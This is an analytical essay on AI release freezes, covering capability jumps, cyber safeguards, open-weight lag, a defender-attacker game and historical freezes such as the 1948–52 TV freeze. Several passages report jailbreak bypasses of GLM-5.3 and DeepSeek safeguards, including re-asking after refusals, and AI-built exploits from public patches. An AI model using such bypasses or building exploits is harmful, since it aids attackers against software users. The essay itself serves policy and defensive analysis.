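The strongest evidence for a jump in general capability comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which uses both public and internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, explains the two most quoted growth rates. If the trend changed with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. If it changed with Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. The title comes from the higher ratio, since two months at 4.28 times the old pace is about 8.6 months of progress.

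The higher ratio depends almost entirely on the score gap between two models that Anthropic announced two months apart. On Anthropic's chart, the score rises by about 8 points, from roughly 153 to 161, which would be only six months of progress at the old rate. The same article notes that Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, was back on the old trend. It also mentions that Ramez Naam tried to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale, which made the jump look smaller, though the conversion may contain errors.

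Anthropic's index and Epoch's table seem to disagree partly because Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, which by April were behind OpenAI's. A big jump for one company can look small on a chart that includes every company. Anthropic attributes the jump to factors other than AI speeding up its research, so the jump isn't evidence that the delay let the company advance faster by using a better research tool.

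METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in February. With a doubling every 3.6 months, that would have grown to nearly 18 hours by April, so METR's estimate is consistent with no jump above the trend, but also with a big one, because 16 hours is a minimum. The article predicted 87 hours by converting the jump on Anthropic's index into doublings. This now looks too high, since even in November the best public models reached only 27 hours, though on METR's harder tasks. However, Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours.

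The jump seems real in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The version of Mythos Preview that went to partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). An earlier internal version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, and some people who thought Anthropic had exaggerated were looking at that version's results.

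The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its own tests. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, faster than its November estimate of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI later described these as some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed. It is unclear whether they began a faster trend or were a one-off.

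Even in this field the jump was uneven. Epoch found clear evidence of progress in exploiting flaws, but much weaker evidence of progress in finding them. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also gave partners up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

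A jump confined to cybersecurity could easily not show up in the general ECI. Epoch AI's separate cyber index includes many cyber benchmarks that the general index leaves out, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can be very capable in its field and still get a low general score.

Large gains on single benchmarks are weaker evidence because the same increase in capability raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. In the formula behind the ECI, each extra point of capability raises a model's expected score by roughly $a/4$ near the middle of a benchmark's range, where $a$ is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slopes of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A gain of 4.75 ECI points would therefore raise the score by up to 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only about 9 on WeirdML.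 If Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a steep enough slope, a few months of ordinary progress could produce a 20-point gain like Astra's.

Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments, while Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. Ordinary progress can't plausibly explain this gain. If scores rose with ECI as steeply as they do on ARC-AGI, it would take about 37 ECI points, or more than two and a half years at the trend rate, and nothing else about Astra suggests general progress on that scale. Astra had probably become much better at one kind of task, and OpenAI also changed two settings in the test setup, which may have helped.

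### What customers could not use after release

Cybersecurity showed the clearest jump in capability, but the public didn't get most of it even when the delays ended. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by distillation. When one is triggered, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in its tests the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. So a customer who moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 in June got four months of general progress at once, but almost no new hacking capability.

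OpenAI did much the same with Astra. At launch, the model reviewed code for security problems and helped patch them, but it refused to write working attacks. OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions for approved defenders over the following weeks.

The classifiers can also make Fable 5's benchmark scores understate the underlying model's capability. If a chemistry question triggers a classifier, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and that answer counts towards Fable 5's score. Artificial Analysis labels its Fable 5 results "with fallback" for this reason. Nobody has published an ECI score for the same model without the rerouting, so the size of the effect is unknown. The real increase in June could have been larger than 0.77 points, though only for people with access to the unrestricted version.

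Much of Anthropic's work during the delay went into building these safeguards. It ran a bug bounty in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets around the safeguards in general, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic also priced Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, which meant that far more people could afford it in June than could have afforded Mythos Preview in April.

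Limited computing capacity slowed the spread of the new models a little. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions until June 22 and then charge extra until it had more capacity, but the model was withdrawn on June 12, before the extra charge began. When OpenAI made Astra available to businesses, access was off by default, so each company's administrators had to enable it.

### If rivals could not release either

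The effect of competing releases can be written as a formula. Let $N$ be the score of a newly released model, $O$ the best score among the same company's earlier public models, and $R$ the best score among its rivals' public models. Whenever the new model takes the lead, the public frontier rises by

$$N - \max(O, R)$$

For Fable 5 this is 162.48 − 161.71, or 0.77. The company's own customers get $N - O$, which was 4.75.

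An industry-wide freeze stops $R$ from rising. If every company had stopped releasing models on April 7 and started again on June 9, the best public model during those nine weeks would have been GPT-5.4 Pro, with a score of 158.55. The frontier would have risen by 3.9 points on June 9, five times the actual step. If the freeze had lasted until September 3 and the best withheld model had been on the trend by then, the step would have been 6.7 points.

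A freeze could hold back the public frontier without covering the whole industry. OpenAI made ten of the 13 models that have led the index since September 2024, Google two and Anthropic one. If only OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped releasing models on April 7, the public frontier would still have been GPT-5.4 Pro in mid-August, because no other company had matched it. The closest, Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 157.33 in July. So the smoothing in 2026 came much more from OpenAI and Anthropic overtaking each other than from competition among many developers.

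The effect also depended on whether Anthropic or OpenAI held back. If Anthropic had never released Fable 5, the public frontier would have been only 0.77 points lower from June to mid-August. If OpenAI had never released any of its models, the best public model in early June would have been Opus 4.8, and the release of Fable 5 would have raised the public frontier by 4.75 points.

From June 26 to July 1, both companies' newest models were unavailable to the general public. The best model the public could use dated from April. The best from any other company, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 7 points behind it, equal to six months of progress at the trend rate. Five days was far too short for a backlog to build up, but the overlap shows that it would take only a few decisions to stop the best publicly available models from improving.

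These counterfactuals assume that each company would have finished the same models on the same dates. That may be wrong, since companies watch each other. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It might have waited longer without that pressure, or launched sooner if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale. There is no way to check, because nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the delays.

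In August the US government was also working on a process for evaluating models before release, which would affect the backlog differently from a freeze. If every new model has to wait a fixed 30 days for review, the public gets each one 30 days late, but the improvement from one release to the next stays the same. The review adds 30 days of progress, about 1.2 ECI points, to the gap between released and unreleased models, and that addition doesn't grow. If reviews instead last until officials are satisfied, they could take longer for stronger models, and several companies' models could then come out together after a long wait. Axios reported that when the administration briefed companies on its framework in early August, the companies still didn't know how long a review would take.

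## From released capability to effects in the world

If several companies released their backlogs in the same week, benchmark scores would jump at once, but the effects would arrive at very different speeds. A hospital that wants a new model to read scans has to test it, train its staff and usually get a regulator's approval. A manufacturer has to reorganise jobs around it. These changes take months or years, so even a sudden jump in capability would affect hospitals and factories fairly gradually. But someone who wants to find flaws in a piece of software, or to collect a model's outputs and train a rival on them, needs only access, some skill and a few days. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open releases, says a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

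### What slows adoption

Security updates are a useful test of how fast organisations change, because installing one is usually free and waiting leaves a known hole open. Software companies still take about 63 days on average to fix a known flaw, according to Edgescan figures that *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses to calibrate a model of AI releases. Rebuilding a workflow around a new AI model is much harder than installing an update, so any change that a whole firm has to agree on will probably take longer than two months.

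Firms also have to find out what a new model can do for them. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation. A year of progress released in one day might change that conclusion at many firms, but each would have to run its own tests to know.

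Part of this learning can happen during a freeze. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the company's sudden success in finding flaws in its browser both to much more capable models and to engineers getting much better at steering them, running them at scale and filtering out false alarms. Engineers could keep improving those techniques on older models during a freeze. That would shrink the adoption gap, but it would also make the jump in capability sharper for prepared users when the freeze ended.

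Serving capacity could limit the most ambitious uses. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. In the worked example of a one-year freeze, however, the longest tasks that models can do become ten times longer. If tokens per task grew in proportion, 4.6 times the capacity would handle fewer than half as many of these longest tasks as before.

Price is a bigger obstacle to broad use than to harmful use. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest model, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If an employee's agents read ten million tokens and wrote one million every working day, they would cost the firm roughly $7,500 a year with Kimi and $15,000 with Opus, before discounts. A firm with thousands of employees would want evidence of a benefit before spending that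 much on each of them. An attacker can spend much less. In the tests behind AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token attempt to break into a simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

Safeguards slow harmful uses as long as the developer controls access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Open-weight models are much harder to restrict. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks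 failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai, but AISI had a similar experience with earlier open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, AISI got around this by asking again.

### What speeds it up

Individual users can switch to a new model within hours because they reach it through subscriptions and software they already have. On the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, Willison ran it with a command he had written two months earlier to work with any service that follows OpenAI's format. Z.ai put a smaller version of GLM-5.3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, under the name Ox Alpha. It quickly became popular, before anyone outside the company could be sure who had made it.

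In software security, one skilled person with a new model can affect millions of people who have never used it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published Firefox fixes to the flaws behind them, and built attacks that could read a victim's files or steal saved passwords as soon as the victim loaded a web page. It succeeded against six releases of Firefox, which has 200 million users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. In similar tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview turned 18 recent Firefox patches into 8 working exploits, and 21 Windows patches into 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

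It is less clear how often criminals do this. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase by mid-September in attacks on previously unknown flaws, and suspected that attackers were still succeeding often enough with old ones. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws followed, which people in the industry call "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He cites reports that emergency responders were strained, which he takes as a sign that the system was working. The number of known flaws therefore rose quickly after the models improved, but the evidence that harm rose as quickly is much weaker, partly because the most prominent recent thefts hit cryptocurrency firms, which thieves were robbing long before the models improved.

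### How far behind are open-weight models?

A released capability becomes hardest to control once an open-weight model matches it, so the time open-weight models take to catch up is a rough deadline for defenders. Estimates of this lag range from two or three months to ten. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes the best open model's score on an index of general capability and counts the days since a public closed model first reached it. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

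The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The lag is also longer on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't easily train on. *how far behind are open models* compares when a closed model and later an open one first passed the same score, in about 110 cases across 17 benchmarks. The newest open model it discusses is DeepSeek V4, from April, so the gap may have narrowed since.

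| What was tested | Lag | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December | 93 days | Raschka |
| General index, Amazon Ergo, December | 177 days | Raschka |
| ECI, average for early 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks, spring | 4–6 months | *how far behind are open models* |
| Private benchmarks, spring | 8–10 months | *how far behind are open models* |
| Cyber tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July | 4–7 months | AISI |
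| Cyber index, GLM-5.3, October | 6–7 months | Barry |

The private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts that sometimes serve them badly. But the gap in ordinary work could be even wider than on private tests, because large closed developers get more feedback from business customers. All of these figures measure the age of the closed models that today's open models match. For a freeze, the relevant figure is how long open developers will need to match today's best closed models. That could take longer than matching earlier ones did if progress at the closed frontier has sped up recently.

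### A freeze that covers only some developers

A freeze is more likely to be partial than total. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models don't cover open-weight models so far. An American law also would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai.

Open-weight developers who stayed outside a freeze and kept up their usual pace would overtake the frozen closed models and shrink the backlog. On the newest estimates, overtaking them would take about three months in general capability and six or seven in cybersecurity. If Chinese developers joined the freeze, leaving only American open-weight developers outside it, overtaking them in general capability would also take about six months. The jump in capability when the freeze ended would be smaller, but only because users had moved to the models with the weakest safeguards. The capability would also keep getting cheaper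 to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

Open developers might slow down without new closed models to copy. Autumn 2026 offered a rough test. For about two months after Kimi K3's release in July, Chinese companies released mostly small, cheap models, while American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. Critics concluded that open developers had depended on copying. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site ifeng, calls K3.1 Pro the most direct counterexample and reports Moonshot's claim that K3's gains came from its own architecture. K3.1 Pro is only one model, and Moonshot could have trained it partly on outputs collected before the defences improved, but it is still a reason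 to expect open developers to keep more than half their pace during a freeze.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. A partial freeze that allows limited release lets selected defenders keep working with the newest closed models and stay ahead. If the freeze also blocks limited release, defenders lose their head start as soon as an open model passes the frozen ones, because attackers then have the same tools.

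### A game between a lab, a defender and an attacker

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues try to calculate what such a head start is worth. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the others respond. An AI lab moves first by choosing how many weeks a defender will have its new model before an attacker does. The lab can choose zero weeks, which gives both the model at once, or an embargo, which leaves both with the old model throughout.

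The defender and attacker then play 48 weekly rounds over a small number of software flaws. The attacker has to detect each flaw and build an exploit for it. The defender has to detect the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The state of the game is the current week, how far each player has got with each flaw, and when any patch shipped. Each week, each player tries one step on one flaw. Shipping a tested patch always works, and every other step succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model.

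An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. The damage is 1 at first and shrinks as users install the patch, so that $t$ weeks after shipping it is

$$1 - \min(1,\ 0.11\,t)$$

which reaches zero after about nine weeks, to match the 63-day average. Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also skip detection and work backwards from it. The game is finite and both players see everything, so it can be solved from the last week back to the first.

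If a step succeeds with probability $\kappa$ each week, it takes $1/\kappa$ weeks on average. The success rates that the paper uses for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview give these average times for a single flaw, leaving out attacks that work backwards from a patch:

| Models in use | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
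| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both players get the better model, both speed up, but the attacker gains more and its lead doubles to about three weeks. If only the defender gets it, the defender moves ahead.

The full solution for two flaws shows the same pattern. When both players have Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare is −13.22, roughly the damage from 13 weeks of attacks on an unpatched flaw, and the attack frequency is 0.34. When the attacker is a generation behind, welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. Moving both players from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview improves welfare much less, from −13.79 to −13.22, and raises attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34.

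The lab subtracts 0.05 from the defender's welfare for each week it holds the model back from general release. Its best choice is a head start of 24 weeks, which improves welfare by 3.48 and lowers attack frequency to 0.27. This welfare gain is more than 90% of the gain from keeping the attacker a generation behind.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The direction comes mainly from two assumptions that seem realistic: the defender has more steps to complete, and patches are installed slowly, which AI doesn't speed up in the game. The success rates are much less reliable, because they come from a panel of five "experts" that were all GPT-5.1 playing different roles. When Landolt and colleagues varied the rates within the panel's range of disagreement, some head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. The 24-week figure depends on the penalty for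 delay, which they picked from a range where an intermediate head start comes out best. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks.

Other simplifications partly offset each other. The attacker attacks whenever it would gain from doing so, which overstates the danger if Sanabria is right that criminals avoid extra work. The defender can see exactly what the attacker is doing, which understates the danger because no real defender can. The most important assumption for a release freeze is that the attacker can't get a comparable model from anyone else during the head start. The paper leaves competition between labs for future work.

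### Three ways to end a freeze

Suppose that when a freeze ends, a company has four tested models waiting, each three months of progress ahead of the last, and that it has a new one ready every three months.

If it releases everything at once, the longest time horizon available to the public grows about tenfold in a day. This matches the game's case with no head start, which leaves the defender little worse off than before. That result is probably too optimistic for a jump of this size, because the game has at most three flaws, and the solved case only two, while real defenders would face thousands of newly discoverable flaws in the same few weeks. A surge like Black October could overwhelm the people who write and install patches, even if each patch were manageable on its own. Companies trying to copy the models would also get a year of new material at once.

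Releasing the older models first, at fixed intervals, works like a ceiling on training that rises in stages. Each release lengthens the public time horizon by a factor of about 1.8, and people can see what goes wrong before the next one. The interval has to be shorter than three months or the backlog never clears. The public catches up after four months with one release a month, and after 14 months with one every two months. The two-month interval gives users about enough time to install patches between releases. But attackers and defenders still get each model on the same day, so in the game this schedule makes the steps smaller without giving defenders an advantage.

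Giving defenders access first gives them an advantage if the head start is long enough. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. By the estimates above, a defender needs about ten weeks to get a single patch out, so two weeks can't have helped much. The limited release of Mythos Preview gave partners much longer. Anthropic released a related model to the public after nine weeks, but that model's safeguards blocked offensive work, so attackers probably had to wait for GLM-5.3's weights, about 20 weeks after the partners got access. Partners found more than 10,000 flaws, according to Fasano and colleagues, and Mozilla alone fixed 271 in Firefox before the public release.

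A head start for defenders delays the public's jump without making it smaller, though, and progress continues in the meantime. A better plan would combine the two approaches by giving defenders all four models on the first day and releasing them to the public in order, one every two months. The newest would then reach the public after six months, slightly longer than the 24 weeks in the game, and no public release would add more than three months of progress. If the freeze had allowed limited release all along, defenders would already have had most of their head start, and the company could use shorter intervals.

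Companies competing for customers would be tempted to release their models early. A government that had imposed a freeze could hold them all to the same schedule, but not developers outside its reach. If those developers had spent the year catching up, attackers might already have the equivalent of the first two or three models, and withholding those models from the public would protect nobody. The head start would be useful only for the newest models, and only until open-weight models caught up with them.

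## What happened when freezes on other technologies ended

Governments have rarely banned the use of a technology while its developers kept improving it, and then lifted the ban completely. A few cases come close enough to show whether a backlog formed and how quickly it was released. They are a weak guide to AI, partly because most also involved waiting customers or a change in politics, either of which could have caused a burst of releases even if no capability had built up.

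### A search through several hundred graphs

In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched broadly for such cases to test the claim that pausing AI training would build up a compute overhang. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for steady progress, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, then unusually fast progress back to the old trend. The fast progress must also come from an input that kept improving during the pause, as chips might for AI. Heninger checked 135 entries in a database of costs and production volumes and 21 case studies of technological progress, and separately brainstormed technologies that a government had banned and later fully legalised.

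Only land speed records came close to returning to their earlier trend. They stopped improving in 1939 because of the Second World War, made no significant progress until 1963, and then rose extremely fast for two years. Cars had begun using jet engines, which engineers had developed for military aircraft. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* attributes four jumps, each worth between 12 and 25 years of earlier progress, to jet-powered cars. The records still didn't quite reach the pre-war trend, and another pause followed.

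Heninger treats the land speed record as a partial case of hardware overhang, but it also looks a bit like a release freeze. Air forces used jet engines for years, while private buyers mostly couldn't get them until after 1958. The delayed gains in speed then came in a burst, but the burst took about five years to start. Record-breaking cars attracted little money, and Heninger suspects that someone would have built a jet car sooner if more had been at stake. AI companies would have far more reason to hurry when a freeze ended.

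The other candidates fit less well. The graph for fibre-optic cables looks most like an overhang, but the pause was technical, because one generation of cable needed three design changes at once when most had needed only one. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began, though Heninger found no usable price data. Supporters of nuclear power say that lighter regulation could make plants ten times cheaper to build. That is much less than a full overhang, which would extend the falling costs of the 1960s to today and make plants a million times cheaper.

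Heninger concludes that there are no good examples of overhang in other technologies, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause. One proposed reason is that temporary bans tend to be extended or turn into permanent rules. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and a conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Bans also drive away investors and skilled people, who may not come back.

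This is decent evidence against treating a jump as the default. But if governments seldom lift bans completely, most of those graphs can't show what happens when they do. A reader also objected in a comment on AI Impacts that for many technologies the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, which a pause stops, whereas for AI it might be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper. Research would also continue during a release freeze, so Heninger's findings apply even less directly.

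### American television stations, 1948 to 1952

On September 30, 1948, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, stopped acting on applications for new television stations. The number of authorised stations had risen from 66 to 109 in the year to June, according to the FCC's *Fourteenth Annual Report* (1948), and hearings had then cast doubt on the engineering behind the national table of channels. According to Time's *TV Thaw*, the ban should have lasted a few months but lasted three and a half years, while officials and the industry dealt with colour television, wartime scarcities and a shortage of channels. The FCC's *Sixth Report and Order* (1952) ended the ban in April 1952, and the Commission began processing applications that July.

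The freeze applied to new permits, so companies that already held permits could keep building stations. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1949) counted 59 stations on the air in March 1949, and Television Digest (1949) counted 85 by October. There were 108 when the freeze ended. Their audience also grew, and by 1952 Americans owned over 17 million sets, according to TV Technology's *Fifty Years Of UHF TV*.

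Technical work also continued. The FCC's *Fifteenth Annual Report* (1950) records more than 200 experimental stations in operation in mid-1949. Engineers studied how to broadcast on ultra high frequencies (UHF), which no commercial station yet used, and manufacturers worked out how to build UHF receivers. As a result, according to the FCC's *Eighteenth Annual Report* (1953), the Commission added 70 UHF channels to the 12 existing very high frequency (VHF) ones, and the number of station places in its national table rose from about 400 to 2,053.

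More than 700 applications were waiting when processing resumed, according to the FCC's *19th annual report* (1954). The FCC granted the first 18 permits on July 11. Television Digest (1953) had predicted that the FCC would authorise 25 to 50 stations by the end of 1952, but it authorised 175. Only 17 of the 175 were broadcasting by then. The table adds later counts from Broadcasting Telecasting (1953) and the Yearbook of Radio and Television (1955).

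| Date | Stations authorised | On the air | Openings per month since the previous row | Source for stations on the air |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 30, 1952 | 108 | 108 | | FCC |
| December 31, 1952 | about 280 | 125 | 3 | Television Digest |
| June 30, 1953 | 483 | 198 | 12 | Broadcasting Telecasting |
| October 31, 1953 | 546 | 315 | 29 | FCC |
| June 30, 1954 | 573 | 402 | 11 | Yearbook of Radio and Television |

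(The last count includes stations that had permission to start but might not yet have done so, and the later rows leave out educational stations.)

Stations opened in a burst, at a peak rate about seven times that of 1949, when owners of the earlier permits were building. The peak came more than a year after the Commission started issuing permits again. Permits came in a much sharper burst, with nearly 400 issued in the first year and a net increase of only about 100 in the second.

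Construction and the Commission's procedures both contributed to the delay. Most of the new stations began with low-powered equipment while they waited for the rest to arrive. The Commission gave priority to cities more than 40 miles from any working station, starting with the largest, and had to hold hearings whenever several companies wanted the same channel. About 600 applications, most of them contested, were still pending in mid-1953.

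Stored demand and stored capability both contributed to the burst that followed the freeze, and comparing VHF with UHF stations helps to separate their effects. Applicants had wanted VHF stations before the freeze, and many could have had one under the old table if the engineering had been sound. UHF stations depended on work done during the freeze. They received 256 of the first year's 398 permits, so stored capability accounts for almost two-thirds of the burst in permits. It accounts for less of the burst in broadcasting. By June 1954, 78% of authorised commercial VHF stations were on the air or cleared to start, compared with 59% of UHF stations.

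Part of the reason was probably that the 17 million sets people owned in 1952 could receive only VHF, so their owners had to modify them or buy a converter to watch a UHF station. Colour did even worse. The Commission had approved a colour system in 1950, but existing sets couldn't show its broadcasts even in black and white without adaptation. In mid-1953 nobody was making the equipment or broadcasting with it.

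Politics explains little of the television burst, though materials becoming easier to get may have helped. The burst was also smaller than FCC chairman Wayne Coy had hoped. Before the freeze ended, he predicted 1,500 stations within five years and 2,500 within ten, according to Time. Time also reported a later FCC count of 496 stations.

The parallel with AI is strongest for the backlog. A rule stopped new products from reaching the public, engineers kept working, and a large stock of applications and new channels built up. The parallel is weaker for speed, because a television company with a permit still had to put up a transmitter, while an AI company can offer a finished model through apps that people already use.

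The television freeze also mostly held back extra stations showing much the same thing, whereas an AI freeze would hold back better models. The counts therefore provide little evidence about whether a sudden improvement in quality is hard for society to absorb. The UHF converters and the unused colour system do suggest that people take up a new capability much faster when it works with what they already own, as most new AI models do.

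### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The moratorium was voluntary and had no inspections. It ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Published tallies differ slightly, but the usual ones are:

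| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |

The Soviet Union carried out all 59 of its 1961 nuclear tests in about two months. One, at roughly 50 megatons, was more than three times as powerful as any earlier explosion. From 1957 to 1962, the United States averaged 36 tests a year, only a little above its 1957 level, so its burst of testing after the moratorium could be mostly postponed tests. The Soviet Union averaged 31, about twice its 1957 level, so postponement alone doesn't explain its burst unless Soviet testing would have grown quickly anyway.

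Design work continued throughout the moratorium. American laboratories kept developing warheads through calculation and experiments with conventional explosives. To check whether a weapon could go off in an accident, Los Alamos also ran dozens of "hydronuclear" experiments, which used so little nuclear material that they released almost no nuclear energy. The experiments revealed safety problems in some existing designs. When testing resumed, both sides therefore had new designs to try, as well as long-standing questions to answer.

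It is hard to say how much of the burst came from that stock, because the politics had changed too. The Soviet Union resumed testing during the Berlin crisis, less than three weeks after the Berlin Wall started going up. Its designers built the 50-megaton bomb in about four months after Nikita Khrushchev approved it that July. They drew on earlier work but did not have a finished weapon ready to test.

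The expectation of another ban probably also contributed to the testing in 1962. American tests had more than doubled in 1958, before the moratorium, when there was no backlog to release. Negotiations continued in 1962 and led the next year to a treaty banning all but underground tests, so both governments again had a reason to test while they could.

AI companies might rush in the same way before a release freeze, launching every model they could. That would shrink the eventual jump. In the worked example of a twelve-month freeze with a three-month testing lag, if companies skipped the lag just before the freeze and returned to it afterwards, the jump would be nine months of progress instead of twelve. But the public would spend a year using a model that its developer had barely tested.

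In another respect, the moratorium on nuclear testing is closer to a ban on large training runs than to a release freeze. Testing is part of developing a weapon, and without it designers can't be sure that a new design works. Under a release freeze, developers can still test their models. Deployment of nuclear weapons also continued, and the American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961, from about 7,000 warheads to about 22,000. So the burst in testing after the moratorium wasn't a burst in weapons reaching military forces, which is the nearer equivalent of a model's release.

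The Soviet Union gained something by choosing when the moratorium ended. Its tests were ready, while the United States began with small underground tests and didn't resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. A release freeze with a published end date would be fairer because every company would have the same chance to prepare, though more releases would come on the first day.

### Battleships after the naval treaties

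The naval treaties between the world wars limited the building of warships, so they resemble a training moratorium more than a release freeze. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the size of their fleets and, with some exceptions, to build no new battleships for ten years. A later treaty extended the pause for the three largest navies until the end of 1936. In 1934 Japan announced that it would leave.

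Britain began two battleships on January 1, 1937, the first day it was free to do so, and three more later that year. Japan began the *Yamato* in November. At about 65,000 tons, it was nearly twice the size that the 1922 treaty allowed, and its designers had started work while the limits still applied. The United States had begun no battleships between 1922 and 1936. It began ten that it later finished:

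| Year | American battleships begun |
| --- | --- |
| 1937 | 1 |
| 1938 | 1 |
| 1939 | 3 |
| 1940 | 3 |
| 1941 | 2 |

Some capability had clearly built up under the naval treaties. The best example is the *Yamato*, whose design far exceeded the treaty limits. Aircraft and engines had also improved greatly, which made aircraft carriers much more useful than they had been in 1922. But the ships still had to be built when the treaties ended. The first new American battleship took three and a half years and the *Yamato* took four, so other governments had years to notice and respond. There would be a similar delay after a training moratorium, but it would last months.

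Rearmament explains the scale of the building better than any overhang does. Construction began slowly and rose as war approached, whereas it should have surged in 1937 if the treaties had been the main constraint on the United States. Congress approved the largest expansion in July 1940, a month after France fell. American yards built more than one hundred aircraft carriers, most of them after the country entered the war. The treaties had never banned carriers completely, and a country at war with Japan would have built many of them whatever limits the treaties had set.

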